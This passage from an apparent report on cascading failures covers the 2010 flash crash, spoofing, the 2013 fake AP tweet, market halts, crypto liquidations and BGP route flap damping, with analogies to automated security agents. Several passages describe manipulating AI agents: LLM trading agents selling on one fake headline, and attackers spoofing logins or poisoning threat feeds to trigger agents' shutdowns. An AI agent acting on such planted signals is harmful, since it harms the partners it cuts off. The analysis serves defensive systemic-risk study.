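If this explanation is right, a company could inspect every security agent in a supply chain and find nothing wrong. In the invented example, the freight company's agent has a rule to shut down the login service after hundreds of failed attempts. The same rule is reasonable if the forty other firms have a second way to log in, and dangerous if they do not. Safety would depend on how much spare capacity the other firms had at that moment, which nobody can learn by testing the agent alone.

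### Markets that lost touch with one another

Arbitrageurs carried the selling from futures to shares, but they also gave sellers in one market access to buyers in another. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) argue in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* that this access failed. Without arbitrage, a large seller has to rely on buyers in the same market, and the price there falls further. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen explains that the stocks whose prices first diverged between trading venues were also the first to crash.

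The two economists, who had the fund's own trading records, estimate that selling in a disconnected market cost the fund between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2.4% to 5.6% of the order's value. When the price gap was widest, an investor could buy E-minis for over 1% less than buyers were offering for SPY.

They call their evidence "suggestive", and the timing supports that caution. According to Aldrich and colleagues, an earlier version of the study dated the breakdown between the E-mini and SPY to about 2:44:27, when the E-mini had already been falling steeply for some minutes. The breakdown may have worsened the last minute before the halt, but it cannot have started the fall in futures.

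Aldrich and colleagues measured the same connection differently, by timing how quickly orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange responded to price changes in Chicago. Until the halt, they responded within about 7 or 8 milliseconds, as usual. After the halt, the response disappeared until about 2:55. Information was therefore still passing between the markets when their prices first diverged, and the halt that is often credited with ending the crash may also have broken that link.

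The researchers suspect that arbitrageurs had reached limits on the size of their positions. A firm that keeps buying futures and selling shares builds up large positions on both sides, and the firms that guarantee its trades cap those positions even if its overall risk is small. For about three minutes after 2:46:30, SPY was at times overpriced by five index points or more relative to the E-mini. At $50 a point, that was a profit of about $250 per contract, but too few firms may have had the spare margin to collect it. The researchers could not confirm this because they had no access to the firms' limits.

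Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, examines why some securities suffered more than others in the crash, without taking a position on what set it off. Madhavan used trades in all US shares from 1994 to 2011 to measure how widely trading in each security was spread across venues. A similar measure for quotes tracked which venues offered the best prices. Securities with more scattered trading before the crash were hit disproportionately hard on 6 May. Madhavan suggests this happened because imperfect links between venues leave each one with a thinner order book. Trading was also more scattered than at any earlier time on record, which may explain why similar earlier shocks had not led to a flash crash.

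Exchange-traded funds seem to contradict this, because their trading was less scattered than that of ordinary shares, yet many fell very far. Madhavan argues that arbitrageurs value such a fund by adding up the prices of the shares it holds, so when those prices became unreliable, arbitrageurs could no longer tell what the fund was worth.

The spread of share trading across many exchanges helps explain how a fall of about 5% in futures could leave some shares trading at one cent. It cannot explain the fall in the E-mini futures themselves, which trade on a single exchange.

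Late price reports may have added to the confusion. Firms that traded shares outside the exchanges had 90 seconds to report each trade. Aldrich and colleagues found that from 2:42:45 some of these reports arrived later and later without being marked as delayed, until the delay reached 90 seconds at 2:46:18. The combined price feed for SPY therefore jumped between current and outdated prices. Gaps of more than 50 cents within a quarter of a second occurred 878 times on 6 May, and at most once on any of the other 33 days sampled. The researchers leave open whether the delays drove traders away or were only a result of heavy trading. They also found that prices kept sliding for about 15 seconds after the E-mini reopened, which makes it less certain that the halt ended the fall.

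Lost connections are a worrying explanation where security agents are concerned, because many containment actions cut connections. When the manufacturer in the example cuts its link to the distributor, it also loses the easiest way to find out that a backup caused the silence. A separate channel that agents cannot shut down, even a telephone number that somebody answers at night, would still let the manufacturer find out. Yueshen suggests that a measure of price gaps between venues might have warned investors three to ten minutes ahead. A count of broken links might give a supply chain a similar warning, but somebody would have to collect it from companies that normally see only their own links.

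### The case against Navinder Sarao

Five years after the crash, on 21 April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao at the request of the US Department of Justice. Sarao traded E-minis for himself, often in orders worth tens of millions of dollars. The authorities accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel.

*Criminal Complaint* (LaBerta, 2015), an FBI agent's sworn statement, describes Sarao's method. In June 2009 he asked his software supplier for a function that would automatically cancel an order if the market came close to it. He then used an automated program to place several large sell orders at once, typically of 200 to 900 contracts each, when the average order in the market was for seven. The program moved the orders with the price to keep them three or four price steps above the best offer to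 sell, where everyone could see them but they were unlikely to trade. Other traders saw what appeared to be a large supply. Sarao could profit by selling contracts and buying them back more cheaply if the price fell.

On 6 May the program ran for more than four hours and 25 minutes in total, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). It changed its orders over 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded. The orders were worth about $170 million to $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all waiting sell orders.

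Aldrich and colleagues tested whether orders like Sarao's move prices. For 34 trading days in 2010 and 2011, they compared the imbalance between waiting sell and buy orders with the change in price over the next five seconds. An extra 2,400 contracts for sale at the price levels Sarao favoured was associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of 1%). The E-mini fell about 500 basis points in the minutes before the halt, some 37,000 times as much. Estimates from a second model, which allowed effects to build up over two minutes, were also tiny. They concluded that Sarao's orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash. But Aldrich called the spoofing allegations themselves "100 percent correct" in UC Santa Cruz's *New paper examines the details behind stock market ‘flash crash’*.

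The timing also counts against a direct effect. Sarao's program cancelled its orders at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. The CFTC had alleged that prices typically rebounded when he switched the program off, but this time they plunged. An indirect effect is harder to rule out. Sell orders outnumbered buy orders by far more than usual in the half hour before the crash, and an average over 34 days may be a poor guide to a market already short of buyers. If some programs watched for such imbalances and withdrew, the false orders could have helped drive buyers away, and those buyers might not have returned when the orders were cancelled. Aldrich and colleagues accept that nobody can now disprove this.

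Sarao's admissions do not establish whether he caused the crash. On 9 November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, out of 22 original charges. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao* summarises the plea as covering more than five years of deceptive orders and at least $12.8 million in gains, and does not mention the crash. In the civil case, the CFTC announced, he admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May. The court found that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance of orders that day, and cited the regulators' earlier finding that the imbalance had contributed to the loss of liquidity, which had in turn contributed to the crash. The court did not find that he caused the crash, and a defendant who is settling a case has reasons to accept the other side's wording.

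The civil order required Navinder Sarao to pay about $38.6 million and banned him from trading for life. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in a British jail, plus a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that prosecutors had asked for no further prison time, partly because he had helped them understand and pursue similar schemes.

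Even if Sarao contributed little to the crash, his method is relevant to security. Influencing other people's programs cost him almost nothing because he only had to supply the evidence they reacted to. An attacker who knew how the freight company's agent worked could send a few hundred failed logins in the distributor's name and let the agent shut down the service. Better thresholds would not solve this, since the attacker could aim just above them. The agent would need evidence that is hard to fake, such as confirmation from the distributor through another channel. But investigators found that Sarao used his main technique on about 63% of the nearly 400 trading days they examined, and almost all of those days passed without a crash, so deception can do damage on that scale only when a system is already close to failing.

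### "Algorithms caused the crash"

Automated trading made the crash faster, and it would be hard to explain a fall and recovery within half an hour without it. But saying that algorithms caused the crash, as people often do, doesn't explain why it happened on 6 May, since the E-mini was just as electronic the day before, when there was no such crash. High-frequency traders' share of E-mini volume was lower on the day of the crash, at 29%, than the 34% they averaged over the three days before, although total volume had more than doubled.

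The phrase also groups together programs that did very different things. Arbitrage programs found buyers in another market for some of the fund's contracts, and a safeguard algorithm halted trading in the E-mini.

People made some of the important decisions. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* notes that the fund's trader could have sold the contracts as a single block, given them to a broker or managed the sale personally. People also decided when their firms would return to the market.

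To show that automation caused the crash, a researcher would have to show that the crash would not have happened if people had placed the same orders in the same market. Nobody can rerun that afternoon, and Aldrich and colleagues point out that outside analysts do not know the rules most of the programs followed. This uncertainty remains even though the E-mini trades on one exchange, which recorded every trade and the account behind it. After a cascade among security agents, investigators would need logs from dozens of companies, some of which might not have kept any.

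## Later market episodes: 2013, 2015 and 2025

Economists still argue about 2010 partly because so much went wrong in the same half hour. Later episodes are easier to analyze. A single false sentence set off the April 2013 episode. Safeguards added to the disruption in August 2015 and January 2016, and in October 2025 cryptocurrency exchanges protected themselves by selling their customers' positions.

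### The false White House report of April 2013

On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) news agency. At 1:07 p.m. Eastern time they posted: "Breaking: Two explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." The main US share indices lost about 1% within minutes. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, cites a Reuters estimate that the fall cut the value of the S&P 500 by $136.5 billion. AP and the White House soon denied the report, and prices recovered almost as quickly as they had fallen.

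Some trading firms run programs that scan the news and trade on it before a person could finish reading the headline. *Twitter Twaddle and the Psychology of Crying (Screaming) Wolf*, in Scientific American, cites a Wall Street Journal report that such programs treated the tweet as true. Many analysts agreed, but R&D World notes that nobody knows for sure what caused the fall. People could read the tweet too, and users shared it 4,000 times in less than five minutes.

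A careful human reader might have spotted the fake. The Conversation's *Why the AP hack is likely to happen again* points out that the tweet broke AP's usual style by using a capital letter mid-sentence and the president's first name, and that no independent source had confirmed it. But a program that trades on news rarely has time to look for a second source, because it makes its money in the fraction of a second before everyone else reacts.

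The programs could act together without communicating because they were reading the same thing. Suppose 1,000 firms each run a news-reading program, and each program sells by mistake on one day in a hundred. If the mistakes are independent, about ten programs sell by mistake on a typical day, and more than thirty would practically never do so on the same day. Now suppose all the programs rely on one feed, which is wrong on one day in a hundred. On 99 days out of 100 nothing happens, and on the remaining day all 1,000 sell at once. The average is ten mistaken sales a day in both cases, but the standard deviation, a measure of how much the daily number varies, rises from about 3 to about 100.

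A firm could not tell these two situations apart using only its own records, because its program makes the same number of mistakes in each. A source's good reputation makes the problem worse, because more firms let their programs act on its reports without checking them. Firms did this with AP because its reports were nearly always right.

This was mainly the spread of a bad signal. Falling prices may also have amplified the selling by triggering stop orders and trend-following programs, which can act on prices alone. International Business Times reports that Canada's main share index fell 0.3% and Brazil's 0.5% shortly after the tweet, but traders there may have been reacting to either the tweet or US prices. The recovery suggests that any such amplification was weak, since the selling stopped once its original cause was gone. This is not conclusive, because prices also recovered within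 minutes in 2010, when there was no false report to deny.

Gandel (2013), in *Tweet Retreat*, recalls that the futurist Jamais Cascio had predicted a very similar episode less than a year earlier, with hackers planting a fake story on a major media site and automated Twitter accounts spreading it. Privacy International's *False tweet sparks market crash via automated trading* observes that the trading algorithms worked as their designers had intended.

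*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tested three language models as traders, and all three sold their whole position after one fake headline. They did the same when given the fake press release that wiped $2.2 billion off the technology company Emulex in 16 minutes in 2000. None of the 15 published trading-agent designs that the paper reviewed both tracks where a report came from and looks for confirmation elsewhere. Using several agents may not help much, because they could make the same mistake even while reading different feeds. The paper cites a study of a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

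In security, an attacker could do the same by hijacking a threat feed, a service that lists malicious addresses, and adding the address of a popular login service. Every subscriber's agent might then block the login service. Deleting the entry would probably lift most of the blocks, but it would not restore credentials that some agents had revoked in the meantime.

### Halted shares and mispriced funds in August 2015

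After the 2010 crash, US exchanges adopted a trading halt for individual shares called Limit Up-Limit Down, which took effect in 2013. It covers all exchanges and off-exchange trading, which fixes a flaw in the pauses the New York Stock Exchange used in 2010.

The rule gives each share a reference price, roughly its average over the previous five minutes, and forbids trades too far above or below it. The limit is 5% either way for large companies and heavily traded funds, and 10% for most other securities. In 2015 both limits doubled during the first 15 minutes and last 25 minutes of the trading day, when prices normally move more. If the best offer to sell drops to the lower limit, or the best offer to buy rises to the upper one, traders have 15 seconds to clear the orders there. If they don't, trading stops for at least five minutes. The LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes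 the same 15-second and five-minute periods, so this part of the rule is still in place.

The halts had worked fairly well for problems in single shares. Their first test in a broad sell-off came on Monday 24 August 2015, after steep falls in markets abroad. The SEC's staff examined that morning in a research note, and Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces most of the note's summary. Before the stock market opened, the E-mini had fallen by its 5% limit, and its exchange paused trading from 9:25 to 9:30. SPY, the fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2% below Friday's close and was down 7.8% by 9:35. By 9:40 it was back above its opening price.

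The SEC's staff found that in those opening minutes the quantity on offer near the current price was more than 70% below normal for the largest companies and more than 90% below normal for exchange-traded products (mostly exchange-traded funds).

The rule produced about 39 halts on a typical day and 1,278 on 24 August. According to the SEC's breakdown, reported in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of those halts were in 327 exchange-traded products and only 220 were in other securities. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts, while a few halted repeatedly. In the New York Stock Exchange report *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016) counted 79 securities that halted at least five times.

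Arbitrageurs can keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings only if they know what those holdings are worth, and a halted share has no current price. If shares making up 30% of a fund are not trading, and their true value could be anything from 0 to 20% below the last price, the fund's value is uncertain by 6%. Arbitrageurs usually trade on gaps of a few hundredths of 1%, so they have good reason not to trade. Without them, a burst of selling can push the fund to its own price limit and halt it, and anyone using that fund to value or hedge another loses a reference point too. Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, gave a similar explanation, quoted in Markets Media's *SEC Eyes Limit Up / Limit Down Tweaks*.

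Halted shares cannot fully explain why funds traded below the value of their holdings. There were only 220 halts outside exchange-traded products, so most of the shares that funds held never halted. Late openings affected more of them. By 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 companies it lists, although the unopened shares were trading elsewhere. Late openings are not a full explanation either. QQQ, a large fund of Nasdaq-listed shares, traded well below the value of its holdings until 9:37, even though Nasdaq had opened all of those shares on time. Wilson and colleagues conclude that late openings were at most a secondary factor. Their employer was responsible for the late openings, but the QQQ example still supports their conclusion.

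They also note that funds holding foreign shares or bonds routinely trade while the markets for those holdings are closed. Traders can therefore manage without live prices if they expect not to have them. The funds that struggled had traders who were used to live prices and suddenly had fewer of them.

In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, SEC economists Gerig and Murphy (2016) examined how the funds that halted differed from those that didn't. Halts were seven times as likely in the quarter of funds with the largest jumps in volume as in the quarter with the smallest. Funds whose prices normally followed the S&P 500 most closely were 21 times as likely to halt as those that followed it least. Investors who want to sell US shares quickly tend to sell broad funds, which would affect many similar funds at once, so a large part of the pattern looks like a common-cause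 failure. But the analysis doesn't cover the order of the halts, so it can't rule out that some led to others.

Trading firms' own safeguards made matters worse, much as in 2010. Wilson and colleagues report that some automated systems probably treated real prices as data errors and shut down until someone could confirm them. For a program built to exploit tiny gaps between a fund's price and the value of its holdings, an enormous gap was normally far more likely to come from a broken data feed than from real prices. The rules behind this mistake, like those that led programs to act on a false report in 2013, would have worked on almost any other day.

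The separate halt for the whole US market, which starts when the S&P 500 falls 7%, also relied on misleading data. SPY fell more than 7%, but the official index fell only 5.2% because it still used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened in New York. The halt therefore never started. The prospect of it still did some harm, because market makers knew that a 7% fall was close and worried about having to hold what they had bought through a 15-minute closure.

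Prices recovered more slowly than they fell. More than 60% of the halts happened because prices were rising too fast, mostly after 9:45, when the wide opening limits halved. If a fund had dropped from $100 to $70, seven rises of 5% would bring it back to only $98.50, and with a five-minute halt after each rise, that would take over half an hour. NYSE Arca, the exchange that lists most US funds, slowed the recovery further by requiring some securities to reopen within 1% of their last price before the halt. A fund that had halted at a badly wrong price then had to reopen near that price, and soon halted again.

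BlackRock, Vanguard, Virtu and other large firms complained about this in a letter to the SEC, *SEC Action to Address Market Structure Issues Related to August 24, 2015* (2016). They wanted exchanges to use the same reopening rules and to wait until buy and sell orders roughly balanced. They still believed the halts had reduced the damage overall. Nobody can check what would have happened without the halts, but the firms had direct experience of that morning's trading and few obvious reasons to overstate the rule's benefits. Exchanges later changed the reopening procedure to make repeated halts less common.

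A company's security agent may similarly depend on data from dozens of partners to judge whether its own systems are healthy. If the partners' agents isolate many machines at once, each isolation may be justified, but the company's agent can no longer tell missing data from an attack and may isolate more machines. Reconnecting could then take much longer than disconnecting did, because each returning machine sends a backlog of data that itself looks suspicious.

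### China's four-day experiment

China introduced automatic trading halts for its whole stock market at the start of January 2016, after a turbulent year. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market until the next day.

The index hit both limits on the first trading day, 4 January. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) reports that it reached the 7% limit seven minutes after the first halt ended. On 7 January the session lasted half an hour, including the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

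In a statement quoted in Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*, the regulator blamed a "magnet effect": as the index neared a limit, investors hurried to sell before they lost the chance, which pushed it towards the limit faster. Analysts cited in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) thought the limits were too low and too close together. When trading resumed after a 5% fall, a further drop of two percentage points would halt trading until the next day, so an investor who might need to sell had little reason to wait.

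Chen and colleagues show that such a rush can happen without panic. Their mathematical model contains two kinds of investors, who differ only in how well they expect shares to do. The optimists borrow money to buy extra shares. This is reasonably safe while the market is open, because they can sell some shares and repay part of the debt whenever prices fall. They can't do this once the market closes, and bad enough news could bankrupt them before it reopens. They must therefore sell all the shares they bought with borrowed money before the market closes.

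The pessimists have to buy whatever the optimists sell, and they will pay only what they think the shares are worth. Their valuation alone therefore determines the price when the market closes, even if they own very little of it. Optimists expect this, so they start selling as the price approaches the limit, which pushes the price closer to it. Surprisingly, the added volatility is greater when pessimists own a smaller share of the market, because the gap between the usual price and the price they would pay is wider.

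The model also implies that anyone choosing a limit based on records from a market without a halt will underestimate how often prices will reach it. The traders in those records had no closure to fear. Once a halt exists, traders behave differently and falls of 5% become more common, so a limit that prices rarely reached in the past may be hit in the first week.

How much of this happened in China is less clear. The regulator said that the halt was not the main cause of the slump, and a market that had just fallen 5% might well have fallen another 2% anyway. The seven-minute gap fits both explanations. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) report in the journal version of the paper that market data support the model's predictions. Kim, Suardi and Zhao found in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to steady the market and delayed its adjustment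 to a proper price. However, not every study of Chinese trading records finds a magnet effect.

The United States had a similar experience on 27 October 1997. A 4.54% fall in the Dow stopped trading for half an hour. The index reached the next limit within 24 minutes of reopening, which closed the market early. Regulators later moved the limits further apart, and they now stand at 7%, 13% and 20%. The length of a halt also matters. CME's halt in 2010 kept traders from selling for only five seconds, so they had little to gain from selling ahead of it.

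Looser limits reduce the incentive to rush, but they also stop fewer crashes. *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes* (Bellia, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) identified 148 small flash crashes in 37 large French shares during 2013, none of which triggered the exchange's safeguards. In one, shares in the engineering company Technip fell 2.35% in 15 minutes and then partly recovered. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reports the same problem in a simulated market. When 400 AI agents read one fake headline, the market crashed in every run, but the US halt for individual shares didn't start in any of the 300 headline runs. The paper found that firms could prevent these crashes with loss limits and an automatic freeze on orders, as long as both operated outside the language model.

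Suppose a freight company announces that its login service will lock everyone out after a certain number of failed logins. At the first signs of trouble, its customers' agents might renew all their sessions early, and the extra load and errors could trigger the lockout they were trying to avoid. Testing against last year's logs would not reveal this, because the agents had no lockout to anticipate then.

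### Forced selling on crypto exchanges, October 2025

Traders who want to bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money mostly use perpetual futures, contracts that resemble the E-mini but never expire. A customer who deposits $1,000 as collateral for a $10,000 bet that bitcoin will rise would lose the whole deposit if the price fell by about 10%. The exchange's risk system closes the position before the collateral runs out, in this case by selling. Chitra (2025) explains in *Autodeleveraging* that exchanges use these forced closures, called liquidations, to make sure they can pay what they owe their other customers.

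When prices fall very fast, a forced sale may bring in too little to cover the customer's loss. The exchange then draws on an insurance fund. If the fund runs out, the exchange turns to a last resort called auto-deleveraging, in which it closes some of the positions of customers who are making money, even though they have done nothing wrong.

On 10 October 2025, news about tariffs set off the largest one-day wave of liquidations recorded in these markets. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reports that several major exchanges resorted to auto-deleveraging that night, and *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) names Binance and Hyperliquid among them. Hyperliquid alone liquidated $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes, according to *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026). This left other customers to cover $304.5 million in losses, and the exchange took $704.6 million from winning positions.

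Each exchange's sales protected that exchange but lowered the price. Arbitrageurs spread the lower price to other exchanges, where more customers fell short of collateral and risk systems sold in turn. Closing winning positions could also add to the fall. Many of the winners had bet on lower prices, some of them probably to offset losses on coins or contracts they owned elsewhere. Once the exchange closed those bets, these customers had unprotected holdings in a collapsing market and an obvious reason to sell. It is hard to establish how many sold.

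This sounds like a textbook cascade, but the one direct measurement points to a weak loop, at least inside a single exchange. Hyperliquid publishes every forced trade, which allowed Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, to estimate the feedback gain of its bitcoin market during the crash:

gain = k × ρ

Here k is the fraction by which the price falls for each dollar of forced selling. The other factor, ρ, is the new forced selling per unit of price fall, where a fall of 1% counts as 0.01. In the first half hour, $100 million of forced sales lowered the price by about 0.33%, which forced roughly another $20 million of sales. The gain was therefore about 0.2, so an initial $100 million of forced sales would lead to only about $124 million in total before the chain died out. In the next 50 minutes each sale moved the price about six times as far, but most of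 the vulnerable positions were already gone, and the gain dropped to 0.14.

On this evidence, most of the forced selling came from the original shock, which pushed many customers past their limits at the same time. Garcia Seuma also compared the $644 million sold on the order book in the first half hour with the eventual total of $733 million. The first figure is about 88% of the second, which gives a gain of about 0.12. This second method is less convincing because it treats all selling in the first half hour as part of the initial shock, so it would miss a chain reaction that ended within 30 minutes. The first method does not have that weakness, although it relies on averages over periods in which the price moved by several percent.

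More seriously, the measurement leaves out the loop between exchanges, as Garcia Seuma acknowledges. Suppose, for illustration, that a sale on one exchange moves the price equally on all of them, and that the other exchanges together have five times as many positions close to liquidation as Hyperliquid. Forced sales of $100 million would then cause $20 million more on Hyperliquid and $100 million elsewhere. The gain for the whole system would be 1.2, so forced selling could keep growing even though each exchange would find a gain below 1 if it measured only its own customers. Public data cannot establish the actual gain for the whole system because Binance no longer publishes records of individual liquidations, as Garcia Seuma notes in an earlier paper, *Where does the criticality live?* (2026).

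Hyperliquid's gain might have been higher without its backstop, a fund that takes over failing positions instead of selling them on the open market. The backstop absorbed about 63% of forced selling after the crash began. In the worst minute, the exchange's risk system closed $641 million of positions, but only $64 million of that reached the order book, where it could push the price down. Garcia Seuma predicts that exchanges without such a fund will have higher gains. Customers with winning positions paid part of the cost of absorbing the failing ones.

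The gain before a crash may not reveal much about how severe the crash will be. Garcia Seuma estimated it ahead of 157 past episodes and found no sign that a higher gain led to a worse outcome. Part of the reason is that the gain's two factors tended to move in opposite directions, so fewer positions were close to liquidation when sales had a large effect on the price. The estimates relied on indirect data for most of the period, and complete data on where customers' limits lie might predict outcomes better.

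Chitra estimates that 95% of trading in perpetual futures happens on exchanges that use the same type of rule for choosing which winning positions to close. A trader who spread positions over several exchanges to reduce risk could therefore have the winning ones closed on all of them for the same reason.

A security agent can pass a problem on to its partners by cutting them off, which resembles selling into a falling market, or it can contain the problem itself, for instance by moving suspicious traffic to an isolated copy of the service. Containing it costs the company more but gives its partners' agents less to react to. The closest match to auto-deleveraging would be a login provider that disconnected healthy customers to save its own capacity, cutting them off from the systems they were using to protect themselves.

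## Internet routers that punish unstable routes

Trading programs react to one another because their owners compete for profit. Internet routers don't trade, but two of their protective rules have turned small, harmless events into outages at networks far from the cause. Engineers eventually rewrote both rules, but the old versions have been slow to disappear.

The internet consists of more than 70,000 networks run by almost as many organisations, according to Gray, Mosig and colleagues (2020) in *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping*. Routers at the edges of these networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. A router announces a route to a block of addresses and lists the networks that traffic would cross on the way. Its neighbour compares this route with others it has received,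 chooses one, adds its own network to the list and announces the result to its own neighbours. When a route fails, a router announces a replacement or, if it has none, withdraws the route. Each router relies only on its neighbours' announcements, and no central computer works out the best paths.

### A penalty that fades with time

In the early 1990s, each time an unreliable line failed or recovered, every router on the internet that kept a full list of routes had to process the change. *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations on Route Flap Damping* (Bush, Pelsser and colleagues, 2013) describes how overloaded routers fell behind with other updates or dropped traffic, which caused more instability and could make routers crash repeatedly. Engineers developed route flap damping in 1993 to stop this. It makes a router ignore routes that change, or "flap", too often. The standard, *BGP Route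 Flap Damping* (Villamizar, 1998), says that damping should not delay routes that are generally stable.

Under this rule, a router keeps a penalty score for each route it receives from each neighbour. By default, routers made by Cisco add 1,000 points when a neighbour withdraws a route and 500 when the route's path changes. When a route returns, Cisco routers add nothing, while those made by its competitor Juniper add 1,000. The score halves every 15 minutes. Once it passes 2,000 on a Cisco router, or 3,000 on a Juniper one, the router ignores the route, even if the route is working again, until the score falls to 750. A router can ignore a route for at most 60 minutes.

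For a penalty P, the waiting time in minutes is therefore

T = 15 × log₂(P / 750).

A penalty of 3,000 falls to 1,500 after 15 minutes and to 750 after 30. If a route fails three times at two-minute intervals, the first 1,000 points have decayed to 912 when the second withdrawal arrives and raises the penalty to 1,912. That has decayed to 1,743 when the third withdrawal raises it to 2,743. The router then ignores the route for just over 28 minutes.

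### One failure that looks like several

This rule is flawed because a route that fails once can collect several penalties. *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) explains why with a small example. Five networks, A to E, all connect to one another, and a sixth, X, connects only to E. A loses its link to a customer and withdraws its route to that customer. E still has a route that B announced earlier, so it tells X that traffic can reach the customer through B and then A. But B has also lost its route through A and switched to one through C, so E soon has to announce another path.

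In Mao and colleagues' example, X receives announcements of the paths E–B–A, E–B–C–A and E–C–D–B–A, and then a withdrawal. None of the three paths works, because they all end at A's broken link. E cannot simply discard every path that includes A, because a withdrawal doesn't include a reason. A might have closed its direct route to E as a matter of policy while still accepting traffic through B.

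X's Cisco router adds 500 points for each new path and 1,000 for the withdrawal, for a total slightly less than 2,500, which is over the threshold. When the link comes back a few minutes later, X ignores E's announcement of the restored route and cannot reach the customer. A penalty of 2,500 takes about 26 minutes to fall to 750. This agrees well with a simulation of the same five networks, in which the problem disappeared if the link stayed down for more than 1,600 seconds, or nearly 27 minutes.

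X's router counts four real messages as four signs of an unstable route, much as the freight company's agent in the supply-chain example misreads the failed logins. In both cases, most of the evidence consists of other systems' responses to the original event.

To find out how long such outages could last, Mao and colleagues simulated groups of up to 20 fully connected networks, with further networks attached at the edge like X. One network withdrew a route and announced it again 500 seconds later. With damping off, every edge network had a usable route within 30 seconds of the second announcement. With damping on, at least one edge network ignored the working route in every run with a group of five. In a group of ten, the slowest took more than 33 minutes to get the route back, and in the largest groups it took about an hour, roughly the maximum the rule allows. The networks inside the group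 never lost the route, because each had a direct link to the one that announced it.

Shortening the delay between announcements made the outages longer. Routers normally wait 30 seconds before announcing another change to the same route, and during that wait they discard many dead paths without announcing them. When the researchers cut the wait to 5 seconds, routers announced more of these paths and penalties rose faster. A security agent that instantly reports every brief disturbance could likewise make its partners' agents more likely to overreact.

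But more connections did not always make the problem worse. The researchers also tested a chain of networks that all connected to one hub. Outages were longest with seven networks in the chain and had almost vanished at twelve. The researchers had expected outages to keep getting longer as the chain grew, because the hub would have more paths to try. The cause was a race between two messages. A larger hub took longer to send updates to all its neighbours, so the message that would have led it to try another dead path usually arrived too late. Differences of less than a second decided whether a distant network lost its route for many minutes, which nobody could have predicted from the damping rule alone.

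Simulated networks are simpler than real ones, so the researchers also reproduced the effect with real Cisco and Juniper routers on default settings. It was less common in a simulated copy of a small part of the internet, appearing in 11 of 50 runs. In a single day of public routing records, they found 8,533 cases of the telltale pattern: at least four announcements of longer and longer paths, followed by a withdrawal. Each case could have made a router with damping ignore a good route, but the records do not show how many did.

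*Route flap damping* (Bush, Griffin and Mao, 2002) gives more direct evidence from a test on the live internet. One network announced and withdrew a block of addresses on a fixed schedule. At 18:00 on 10 August 2002, it made a single withdrawal. The table shows every message that then arrived from one distant network, with the penalty a router on Cisco's settings would have calculated.

| Time | Message | Penalty |
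|---|---|---|
| 18:00:15 | New path | 500 |
| 18:00:41 | New path | 990 |
| 18:01:41 | New path | 1,445 |
| 18:03:06 | New path | 1,853 |
| 18:03:35 | Withdrawal | 2,812 |
| 18:04:03 | New path | 2,752 |
| 18:04:31 | Withdrawal | 3,694 |

A single withdrawal produced seven messages in about four and a half minutes. The final penalty would have taken about another 34 minutes to fall to 750. A network that buys a second connection to protect itself against failures gives other routers more paths to try, so it may receive more penalties when it fails.

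Damping can also trigger more damping. When a router starts to ignore its only route to some addresses, it withdraws that route from its neighbours, which then raise their own penalties for it. Mao and colleagues did not measure how often one suppressed route led to another, so their results do not provide a feedback gain for damping alone. In their examples, most of the extra messages came from the ordinary search for another path. This search always ends, because a router rejects any path that already includes its own network and the possible paths eventually run out. Security agents have no comparable limit. The manufacturer's agent could cut a link, restore it and cut it again for as long as the evidence kept changing.

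### Twenty years of repairs

Mao and colleagues proposed a correction based on the order in which paths appear. During a search, a router announces steadily worse paths until none is left, whereas an unstable line produces updates that alternate between better and worse. Their version of damping therefore adds a penalty only when the updates switch direction. In simulations, it removed the false suppressions in every layout they tried and still caught routes that kept failing, after at most eight extra messages. But the receiving router needs the sender's ranking of its paths, which BGP messages do not include, so manufacturers would have had to change the software at both ends.

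They never made the change. Smith and Panigl (2006), writing for a forum of European network operators in *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations On Route-flap Damping*, found no demand for it among internet providers. They cited a case in which one route withdrawal produced 41 events a few networks away. Routers had also become powerful enough to cope with most flapping, so damping had lost much of its purpose. Smith and Panigl concluded that "the cure has become worse than the disease" and advised providers to switch damping off.

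But a few routes still caused a lot of work. When researchers measured the traffic at one router for a week in 2010, 3% of address blocks accounted for 36% of the messages. *Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, 2014), an internet standard known as RFC 7196, therefore recommended keeping the rule but raising the threshold to at least 6,000, or 12,000 for cautious operators. The table shows what different thresholds would have done in that week.

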